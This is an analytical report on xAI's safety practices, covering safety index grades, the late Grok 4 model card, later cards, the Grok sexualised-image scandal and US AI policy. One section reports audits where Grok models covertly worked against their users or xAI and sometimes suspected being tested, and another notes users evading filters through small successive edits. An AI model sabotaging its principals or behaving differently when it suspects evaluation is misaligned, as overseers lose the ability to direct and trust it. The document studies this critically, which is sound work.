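| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

xAI had been fourth in the previous edition, with a D. Its framework earned a better grade than its conduct as a whole, though only slightly better than those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that haven't published a framework at all. The institute found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI. It also complained that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The release of Grok Code Fast 1 supports that complaint.

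The graders already take extinction risk seriously, and one of them, Stuart Russell, advised on the pause letter. They would probably mark any AI company harshly, and they gave none an overall grade above C+. The gap between xAI's grades and those of its American competitors is therefore more informative than the F. That gap may partly reflect how little xAI discloses, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire and xAI did not.

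The experts finished gathering evidence four weeks before the June version took effect, so they graded the framework it replaced. The June version makes acceptable risk a condition of release, which partly answers the complaint about procedure, but the experts might well have marked it down for removing the limits. The institute criticised several companies for thresholds that nobody can measure, and advised Anthropic, which ranked first, to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers. xAI had been ahead of Anthropic in that one respect for ten months, although its numbers were poor.

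xAI's competitors have been retreating too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. In its June text, xAI moved the other way by promising not to continue developing a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, but it has not published the line at which it would stop.

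## The release of Grok 4 and xAI's release practices since

xAI put Grok 4 on sale on 9 July 2025, six weeks before it published either a finished safety framework or a model card. Until then, nobody outside the company could check what it had tested.

### The launch, day by day

Musk presented Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream on a Wednesday night, the day after Grok had called itself MechaHitler on X. CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reports that he called it "the smartest AI in the world" and said it would get a perfect score every time on the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

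His claims grew as the evening went on. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), he first said that Grok was smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline. A few minutes later he called it "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that he said it was better than Ph.D. level. His claims had some basis. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported that Grok 4 had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

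Musk told viewers, "We need to make sure that the AI is a good AI," according to NDTV's *About Grok 4*. But he and his team never mentioned the previous day's posts. They promised a coding model for August and another new product for September, so xAI had announced its next launches before publishing any safety results for Grok 4.

Users soon found faults in Grok 4. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and repeated it. It also looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI changed the system prompt to stop both behaviors and published the new wording. The programmer Simon Willison, who was tracking the faults on his blog, complained that the model "isn't even accompanied by a model card" (Willison, 2025).

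By 17 July safety researchers at two competitors had publicly criticised the launch. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of safety reporting "reckless". He wondered what tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that there was no information about dangerous capabilities. He said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done", as quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*.

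Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI didn't answer when Nolan asked whether a card existed or was coming (*Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

Marks and Barak worked for companies that compete with xAI, but anyone could check their main complaint, and it was correct. xAI's silence also went against commitments it had signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, which, as Nolan pointed out, included disclosing what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks.

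### What the August card revealed

The card that xAI published on 20 August partly supports Hendrycks, because it contains the kind of tests he had mentioned. The results also show why outsiders had wanted to see them. xAI called biology its "area of highest concern". Human experts score 22 per cent on the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, while Grok 4 scored 60 per cent through the developer interface and 71 per cent on xAI's website. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, by 47 per cent to 38.

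These scores measure what the model knows, and xAI turned off the model's safeguards to get them. With safeguards on, Grok refused almost every harmful request in the company's tests. Unnamed outside testers found it worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. xAI concluded that the overall risk was low.

The card describes the product on sale in August. xAI wrote that it had "deployed" filters against questions about biological weapons because Grok was so good at biology, but it didn't say when. If the filters were in place on 9 July, the delay deprived the public only of a document. If xAI added them later, then for up to six weeks it was selling a model that outscored virologists but lacked the main safeguard xAI thought such a model needed. Barak's complaint about chemical weapons gives some reason to suspect that the filters came later, though a chatbot can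 give such advice despite a filter.

The card also does not make clear whether xAI had the virology results before the launch and withheld them, or released the model first and measured the danger afterwards. Hendrycks's reply suggests that xAI had at least some of the results before the launch.

Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service and so had no commercial reason to disparage it, ran its own tests of the model. Its customer page, *Grok 4*, says the company found the model "less aligned" than others it offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores for resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

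### The record from Grok 3 to Grok 4.7

xAI has become much faster at publishing cards since then. The table covers its main models.

| Model | Released | Card dated | Dangers xAI reported testing | Outside safety testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None by July 2025 | None | None reported |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Crime, biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation, lying | Hacking (unnamed) |
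| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Largely as for Grok 4 | Not confirmed |
| Grok 4.20 | By March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | As for Grok 4, plus sabotage | Refusals, deception and scheming (unnamed) |
| Grok 4.3 | 30 April 2026 | Date not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-harm, child abuse, lying | None named for biology or hacking |
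| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | As for Grok 4.5 | Hacking (unnamed); radiological and nuclear requests (Scale AI) |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Not confirmed | Biology and hacking | Not confirmed |

Two smaller models, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, also have model cards. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 is dated two days before the release date given in *Grok (xAI)*, a reference page on the models at systems-analysis.ru. Grok 4 Fast was released on 19 September 2025.

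xAI's model card for Grok 4.20 was also late. Cloudflare's page *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* lists a version numbered 0309, which suggests it dates from 9 March, and xAI's card of 7 April describes the model as already available to the public. Microsoft's page *Grok 4.3* refers customers to a card for that model.

The trade publication Forkast reported that Grok 4.5 came out without a model card, and one followed six days later. Forkast made the same complaint about Grok 4.6 in *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), published the day after that model came out. The Grok 4.6 card bears the date of the launch, so either Forkast missed it or xAI posted it a little later than the date suggests.

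xAI's competitors have released models without cards too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month and said it wouldn't publish one, because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. xAI's delay with Grok 4 was therefore about twice as long as Google's. OpenAI's excuse was not available to xAI, which was advertising the smartest AI in the world.

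A delay in publishing a model card matters more when models come out quickly. In June 2026 Musk said that xAI would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The company has not quite done that, since SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a further-trained version of Grok 4.5, but new models did appear in July, August and September. If the card for Grok 4.5 had taken as long as the one for Grok 4, it would have come out a week after Grok 4.6 replaced Grok 4.5.

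Musk doesn't seem to think highly of such documents. At the end of April 2026, three weeks after xAI had published its latest card, OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card". He smiled and replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" The term is informal, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* explained, and he may have been teasing the lawyer.

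### What the newer cards leave out

The card for Grok 4.20 was the best that xAI had published on loss of control. xAI used an automated tool to test the model in invented situations. In one set, the model discovered that the people it worked for were doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village. Grok 4.20 secretly or openly worked against its user in 14 per cent of these tests and against xAI in 4 per cent, compared with 23 and 12 per cent for Grok 4.

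People can't reliably direct a model that acts on its own judgement whenever it thinks the cause is good enough, even if the act may sound admirable, such as sabotaging someone who is flooding a village. The model may also have misjudged the situation. Across all the audits, Grok said in 9 per cent of cases that it suspected a test, and xAI acknowledged that Grok might have suspected one at other times without saying so.

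xAI published no such audit for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6. Both cards test lying and sycophancy, which have some bearing on control, but neither reports whether the model would sabotage its user or its developer. xAI may still run these tests privately. Grok 4.5 came out in the same month that OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, so it was an odd time to stop publishing them.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) did introduce a useful test of whether a programming agent claims to have done work that it hasn't done. Grok 4.5 scored 84 per cent for honesty, against 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 59 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. This suits a programming tool better than a test that pressures it to lie to the press. A month later it was missing from the card for Grok 4.6.

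The purpose of the cards has also changed. xAI writes that the "primary purpose" of the two recent ones is to describe what the models can do. The Grok 4.6 card has 21 pages on coding, office work, engineering and similar skills, and 11 on safety. That is still more on safety than in the Grok 4.20 card, which was only eight pages long in total, but xAI now publishes its safety results in a document that mostly promotes the model.

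Some of the material in the sales part also belongs in the safety part. xAI measures how well Grok can do its engineers' work, and hopes that models able to help train their successors will speed up progress. It told an early version of Grok 4.6 to make xAI's chat service faster. In five hours the model tried 297 changes and submitted seven, three of which xAI put into use. The gains were small, between 1.5 and 3.1 per cent.

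Grok 4.6 scored 61 per cent on 29 tasks drawn from the engineers' work, compared with 56 per cent for the best Anthropic model tested and 52 per cent for the best from OpenAI. xAI devised the tasks and ran them on its own software, so the lead may not mean much. But AI that improves AI is one of the main ways people fear losing control of the technology, and xAI's cards present it as a selling point, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all treated it as a danger to track.

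Outside testing is hard to judge because xAI rarely says who did it. It let outsiders examine an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming, but didn't name them or publish their findings. For Grok 4.6, unnamed evaluators "corroborated" xAI's own results on hacking. In the card for that model, xAI thanks 14 organisations by name, nearly all for running tests of useful skills. There can be good reasons to keep details of a hacking test private, but they seldom apply to the tester's name. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index, partly because OpenAI works with a variety of outside testers.

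xAI also corrected the Grok 4.6 card five days after its release. The corrections covered the tests of hacking safeguards, self-harm and lying, among others. It is to the company's credit that it listed them, but it didn't give the old figures, so readers can't tell how wrong they were or in which direction.

### Who does the safety work

Very little is known about how many people work on safety at xAI. Musk said in court that the company had just a few hundred employees, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on the forum Hacker News, which would limit the safety staff to a few hundred at most. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but xAI could have one without describing it.

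The model cards show that xAI has built its own tests of hacking, biology and sabotage, trained filters, and changed how it penalises deception during training. A handful of capable people could do all of this. The cards can't show whether those people could delay a launch, which matters more than their number in a company that wants to release a model every month. Hendrycks is the best-known person involved in xAI's safety work, but he is an adviser who runs another organisation.

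### Does a model behind the frontier add any danger?

xAI has a reasonable defence of its early record. If a more capable model is already on sale, someone who wants to build a weapon gains little from a weaker one. xAI used this argument itself in the Grok 4.20 card. The model solved 53 per cent of the problems in a hacking test, which "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities", so xAI did not think it added much to the risk of cyberattacks.

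The argument fits xAI's position in the spring of 2026 fairly well. In court, Musk ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Chinese open-source models ahead of xAI. Grok 4.3, released that same week, later scored 1,085 on a test of office work in which graders compare the output of two models, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,490. By the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer GPT-5.5 about nine times out of ten. Grok had not become any better at virology either, since Grok 4.20 and Grok 4 did about equally well when xAI ran the same test on both.

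But an attacker needs a model that is able to help and doesn't refuse. Attackers can choose the model whose refusals are easiest to get around, so a slightly less capable model with much weaker safeguards can be more dangerous. Grok 4.20 carried out 30 per cent of the harmful tasks in one test, so xAI needed to compare the model's safeguards, as well as its capabilities, with those of the leading models. Otherwise every company except the leader could excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a more capable model.

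The defence is weakest for Grok 4, where xAI most needed it. xAI had launched Grok 4 as the best model in the world, with some evidence, and it outperformed experts at virology. *The Verge* reported that in the two months before the launch, Anthropic and OpenAI had both added safeguards because they thought their models were getting close to being useful for biological or chemical weapons. If their chatbots refused a request, the user could try Grok 4, which Microsoft found easier to jailbreak than the other models it tested.

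By August 2026 xAI was again close to the leading AI developers. *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026) reports xAI's claim that the model matched GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.6 came second on the office test, after Anthropic's Opus 5, but was well behind on some long programming tasks. In a hacking test, it reproduced 80 per cent of the known security flaws, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

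That hacking test also shows why it is useful for every company to publish a card. In July, xAI's chart put Grok 4.5 first and GPT-5.5 behind it. Opus 4.8 scored zero because, as a footnote explained, it had refused the task. In August, xAI replaced its competitors' scores with the scores those companies had published for their models without safeguards. GPT-5.5 moved ahead of Grok 4.5, and Opus rose from zero to 78 per cent. xAI could only work out how close it was to the frontier because OpenAI and Anthropic had published those results.

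xAI's published safeguards improved as its models caught up. In xAI's own test, Grok 4.6 complied with fewer dangerous hacking requests than its competitors did. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported that the company claimed records for Grok 4.7 at blocking malicious requests in both hacking and biology. If those results hold up in tests outside xAI, the combination of high ability and doubtful safeguards was at its worst in the summer of 2025, when xAI was publishing nothing.

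### Letting the public find the faults

Another defence is that millions of people on X will find a model's faults faster than any laboratory. This was true of the faults that made Grok notorious. Users noticed within days that Grok was searching for Musk's opinions, and xAI fixed the problem and published the change. Users also exposed a fault by asking Grok for its surname, which xAI might not have thought to do in months of testing.

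Relying on users to report faults after release works when a fault is easy to see, does limited harm and can be undone. Someone who gets useful help with a pathogen won't report it, and users can't report that a model is hiding something from them if it hides it well. In the worst cases, the public would first learn of the fault from the disaster it caused.

Even when a fault is visible, changing the system prompt may not fix its cause. The researcher Qian Zhang told *The Verge* that if the Hitler episode could happen, "a lot of other things can happen", and that xAI couldn't adjust the system prompt for each one. The software developer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, argued that the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because a small change of prompt doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism.

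xAI has since moved away from this way of finding faults. Employees of SpaceX and Tesla had Grok 4.5 for at least ten days before its release. It and Grok 4.6 then went to programmers and business customers first, with X to follow at a later date. This is a more cautious way to release a chatbot that might say something appalling in public. It also means that the crowd on X was no longer the first to test xAI's most capable models, which makes the tests that the company runs and publishes beforehand more important.

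## The sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of X began replying to photographs of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Grok altered the photographs and posted the results publicly in the same threads. Some of the people in the photographs were children. Within two weeks Grok had posted millions of sexualised images.

### What made it possible

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making such a picture used to take some work. The abuser had to find a "nudifying" app, get photographs of the victim, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, the tool and the photographs were in the same place, and Grok published the result itself.

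The images followed from xAI's decisions to let people edit photographs of others without their consent, have Grok answer in public and charge nothing at first. The editing feature came out on 29 December, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

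*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. The new feature probably explains part of the increase, but Musk had also shown his followers what to ask for.

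The abuse was easy to foresee, because nudifying apps had existed for years and users had been getting Grok to put women in lingerie since May 2025. If Grok checked whether the people in photographs were real, were children or had consented, those checks failed on an enormous scale.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

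### How many images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech. It estimated that Grok posted three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, about 23,000 of them showing children. Its researchers used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children.

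The arithmetic is correct. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 pictures, and its plausible range is about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither margin allows for mistakes by the AI tool.

The definition of a sexualised image matters more to this estimate than the sampling does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and did not look at the users' requests. The three million therefore include an unknown number of images of invented people, and of adults who, like Musk, asked for pictures of themselves in a bikini.

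Vergnolle overstates the finding when she writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's number is a central estimate, and a picture of a child in swimwear can meet the Center's definition without meeting the legal one. The pictures could still be vile. In one case, somebody had Grok alter a selfie a girl had taken before school to show her in a bikini.

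The *Times* and AI Forensics also measured the surge. The *Times* reporters ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images, both sexualised and not, 2 per cent of which showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The margins of error below are calculated from the sample sizes and assume random sampling.

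| Study | Period | Sample | Result | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Over 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | 0.7 points |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | 65% sexualised men, women or children | 0.7 points |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | At least 41% sexualised women | 0.1 points |
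| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image | 3.05% intimate images made on request | 0.2 points |

The fall from 65 to 3 per cent exaggerates the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower test than whether somebody in the picture is wearing a swimsuit. They counted a case only if a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied.

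### What xAI changed

In his first public reaction, on 2 January, Musk wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture Grok had made of a toaster in a bikini. X put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

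Around 8 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. The number of images fell sharply, but other users could still alter photographs with X's "Edit image" button or in the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

Musk said the same day that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made with Grok. His statement didn't address most of the complaints, which were about children in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, found that people had used the Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 pictures of children in the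 Center's sample were still on X.

Conger and colleagues found that where xAI applied the new rule, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule didn't cover the app or the website. xAI restricted image generation there to subscribers in March, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still on the platform.

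Fontana and colleagues provide the best test of the changes on X itself. They had ten accounts open Grok's page of replies at random times and record the latest conversations. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the conversations with images, and a researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding them lowers the rate of confirmed cases only from 3.05 to 2.94 per cent. The researchers counted only requests that Grok fulfilled, so the rate doesn't show how often it refused.

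The abuse continued throughout the five weeks of the study. Only 5 per cent of the confirmed cases involved swimwear, while 60 per cent involved making someone's clothes more revealing. Users asked for a few open buttons, sheer fabric or a different pose, and often combined several edits. About 81 per cent of the targets looked female.

Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, or about 34 each, in a sample that included only some of Grok's conversations. Since X had restricted these requests to subscribers, it presumably had payment details for all nine.

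### Regulators and courts

The countries that blocked Grok got the quickest results. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked it in mid-January and restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia lifted its block after X announced new safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

Britain has moved more slowly. Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had protected people from illegal content. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction and announced that its staff would test Grok on X from their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact, search the web or produce pornography.

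Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the case was still open. X had fixed a fault, largely unrelated to Grok, that let some unverified users see pornography, and Ofcom had dropped its work on children's access to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said that the subjects had not consented.

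The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle published her article. An EU-wide ban on nudification tools took effect that week. French prosecutors had X's Paris offices searched in February, and Musk ignored a summons to a hearing in April. Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken the country's privacy law.

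California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued the company in California over sexual images that a Grok user had made from their pictures. Baltimore also sued xAI, alleging that it had broken consumer protection law. Plaintiffs have since accused xAI of lacking "industry-standard guardrails" and of training its model on child abuse material. xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification in court in July, but failed to have it suspended.

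### Whether the episode bears on extinction risk

Undressing someone in a photograph is far less serious than killing everyone, but preventing either requires a company to foresee the harm and act early, even if it loses users. This abuse was predictable and Grok itself published the evidence, yet X took two weeks to forbid it. An engineered virus, or a model that hid its intentions, would give much less warning.

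The argument is weaker because xAI seems to have been mostly unwilling, rather than unable, to stop the abuse. Grok largely stopped making bikini pictures within days of the January rule, so the company could have imposed that rule before launch. Vergnolle believes that xAI removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She points to a report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

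xAI's unwillingness to block the images can be defended. Musk regards loose content rules as a matter of principle, and when British ministers threatened X he accused them of wanting "any excuse for censorship". A company that allows pictures of people in bikinis can still be strict about more dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. xAI was filtering questions about biological weapons months before the scandal, and its own tests suggest that Grok 4.6 is strict about hacking. The technical problems also differ, since detecting revealing clothes in an image doesn't help to keep an AI from escaping.

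X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, so Grok was breaking X's own rules by making these pictures. xAI had similarly released Grok Code Fast 1 despite its own limit on lying. A safety framework is also a set of written rules, and in both cases the rules did not determine what the company released.

The later changes don't fit the defence well either. If loose content rules were a firm principle, xAI should have kept them despite the pressure. Instead it tightened them in stages and made the biggest changes where the pictures were most public. The Minnesota lawsuit looks more principled, though xAI also has a financial reason to fight that ban.

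xAI has shown some signs of wider learning. Its model cards have reported tests related to child abuse since Grok 4.5 in July 2026. But Grok 4.20, whose card appeared three months after the scandal, carried out more harmful tasks than Grok 4 had. These changes suggest that xAI can fix a specific fault once people complain about it, but doesn't reliably look for other faults.

That is a poor way to guard against malicious use, where people can use the same methods. Users got round Grok's rules by making one small edit after another, much as someone might split a forbidden question about a pathogen into smaller ones. A filter that judges each request separately can miss both. A few persistent users among millions can make thousands of sexualised images, but a single user could be enough for a biological attack.

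The episode is much weaker evidence about loss of control. Grok did what its users asked, and xAI could change Grok's behaviour within days once it decided to. Neither would be true of an AI that had escaped its developers' control, so anyone who fears that outcome most, as Musk says he does, would learn more from the sabotage tests that xAI stopped publishing in July.

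## Musk, the Trump administration and the 2026 order on testing AI models

Countries that blocked Grok got xAI to change its rules on images within weeks. The US government has more power over xAI than any other, and Musk helped elect it. He endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and spent roughly $290 million on that year's elections, more than any other known donor.

Trump was already promising to repeal the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden's order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government but relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* The reporting requirement started at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. When Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, he was also backing a candidate who had promised to repeal its closest federal equivalent.

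Donors choose a candidate for many reasons, and Musk talked far more about immigration, free speech and government waste than about AI. But someone who sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of annihilation might be expected to put AI policy first.

### Musk in and out of government

Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Musk joined the administration the same day to run the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that cut federal staff and spending. He left at the end of May.

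The cuts threatened the government's own AI testers at the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In February 2025 news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recent hires, which would have badly weakened the new institute. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety".

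The institute survived, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. There is no public sign that Musk singled it out for cuts or tried to protect it.

Within days of leaving, Musk called Trump's budget bill a "disgusting abomination". Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. In July Musk announced a new political party, but he soon dropped the idea. The two men shook hands at a memorial service in September and dined together at the White House in November. By May 2026 Musk was again one of the donors the Republicans' future fundraising could depend on, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a *Washington Post* story that the *Mumbai Mirror* reprinted.

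### Federal contracts for Grok

The quarrel didn't stop the government from buying Grok. The first contract came six days after Grok called itself MechaHitler.

| Date | Customer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Defense Department | Up to $200 million, with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| September 2025 | General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies | Grok for 42 cents per agency until March 2027 |
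| December 2025 | Defense Department | Grok to join GenAI.mil, an AI platform for about three million military and civilian staff |
| February 2026 | Defense Department | Grok allowed on classified systems |

The sums are small for xAI. Training Grok 4 alone probably cost several times the $200 million ceiling, and 42 cents is a promotional price. But SpaceX, xAI's owner, relies on the government for a large part of its rocket business. Trump's threat in 2025 showed Musk how much he could lose by falling out with the president.

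In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't loosen contract terms that barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms that month.

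### State laws and "woke AI"

Musk has said little publicly about federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law or policy. In 2025 he attacked a budget bill whose House version would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, ruling out anything like SB 1047, but his complaints were about the national debt. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 without any visible help from him.

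Trump tried again by executive order on 11 December 2025. DWT (2025), a law firm, described the order as an attempt to override or penalise burdensome state regulation. The order also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would preempt state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Musk doesn't appear to have campaigned for the order. But xAI sued California over its training-data law 18 days after the order, and the Justice Department supported its suit against Colorado, so the company has benefited from the policy.

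The administration has applied that policy selectively. In May 2026 Semafor reported that the White House had allowed OpenAI to seek state regulations despite the December order. Musk could probably have supported a state safety law without breaking with Trump.

The July 2025 order against "woke AI" is much closer to Musk's own views. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first is Musk's favourite phrase, but there is no public evidence that he influenced the wording, and he was trying to start a rival party that month. xAI seems to have treated the order as a sales opportunity, since it was already marketing Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to politically correct chatbots.

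The order also has the problem Musk identified in programmed morality, because officials have to decide what counts as neutral. xAI can fairly answer that a government is free to choose what it buys, whereas Colorado tried to regulate what xAI sold to everyone. But if political pressure on an AI's answers can drive it insane, it shouldn't matter whether the pressure comes from a regulator or a customer.

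### The draft order of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that officials began to worry about what such models could do to banks, hospitals and the government's own computers. They spent weeks negotiating an executive order with one another and with the industry.

Most of the draft concerned the government's own defences: stronger federal networks, more cybersecurity hiring and a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Under a section on pre-release testing, a developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model", then give agencies access up to 90 days before release so they could look for dangerous hacking abilities and prepare defences. The draft explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence or approval.

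Even so, xAI had a commercial reason to want a window shorter than 90 days, because it planned to release a model every month. If it had submitted Grok 4.5 on the day in July when the model came out, and the agencies had used the whole window, the model would have reached the public in early October, after Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 were both ready.

On 5 May, sixteen days before the planned signing, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had nonetheless signed agreements letting the government's CAISI evaluate their models before release. Companies frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and officials from other agencies can take part in the tests. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in August 2024, 21 months before xAI.

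NIST's announcement includes no minimum testing period and no requirement that xAI submit every model. CAISI may have been among the unnamed evaluators who checked Grok 4.6's hacking results in August, but xAI has never said so. The agreement makes it unlikely that Musk objected to pre-release testing itself, but he could still have objected to a 90-day window or to giving intelligence agencies a larger role.

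### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It called the event off about three hours before the ceremony, when some guests were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

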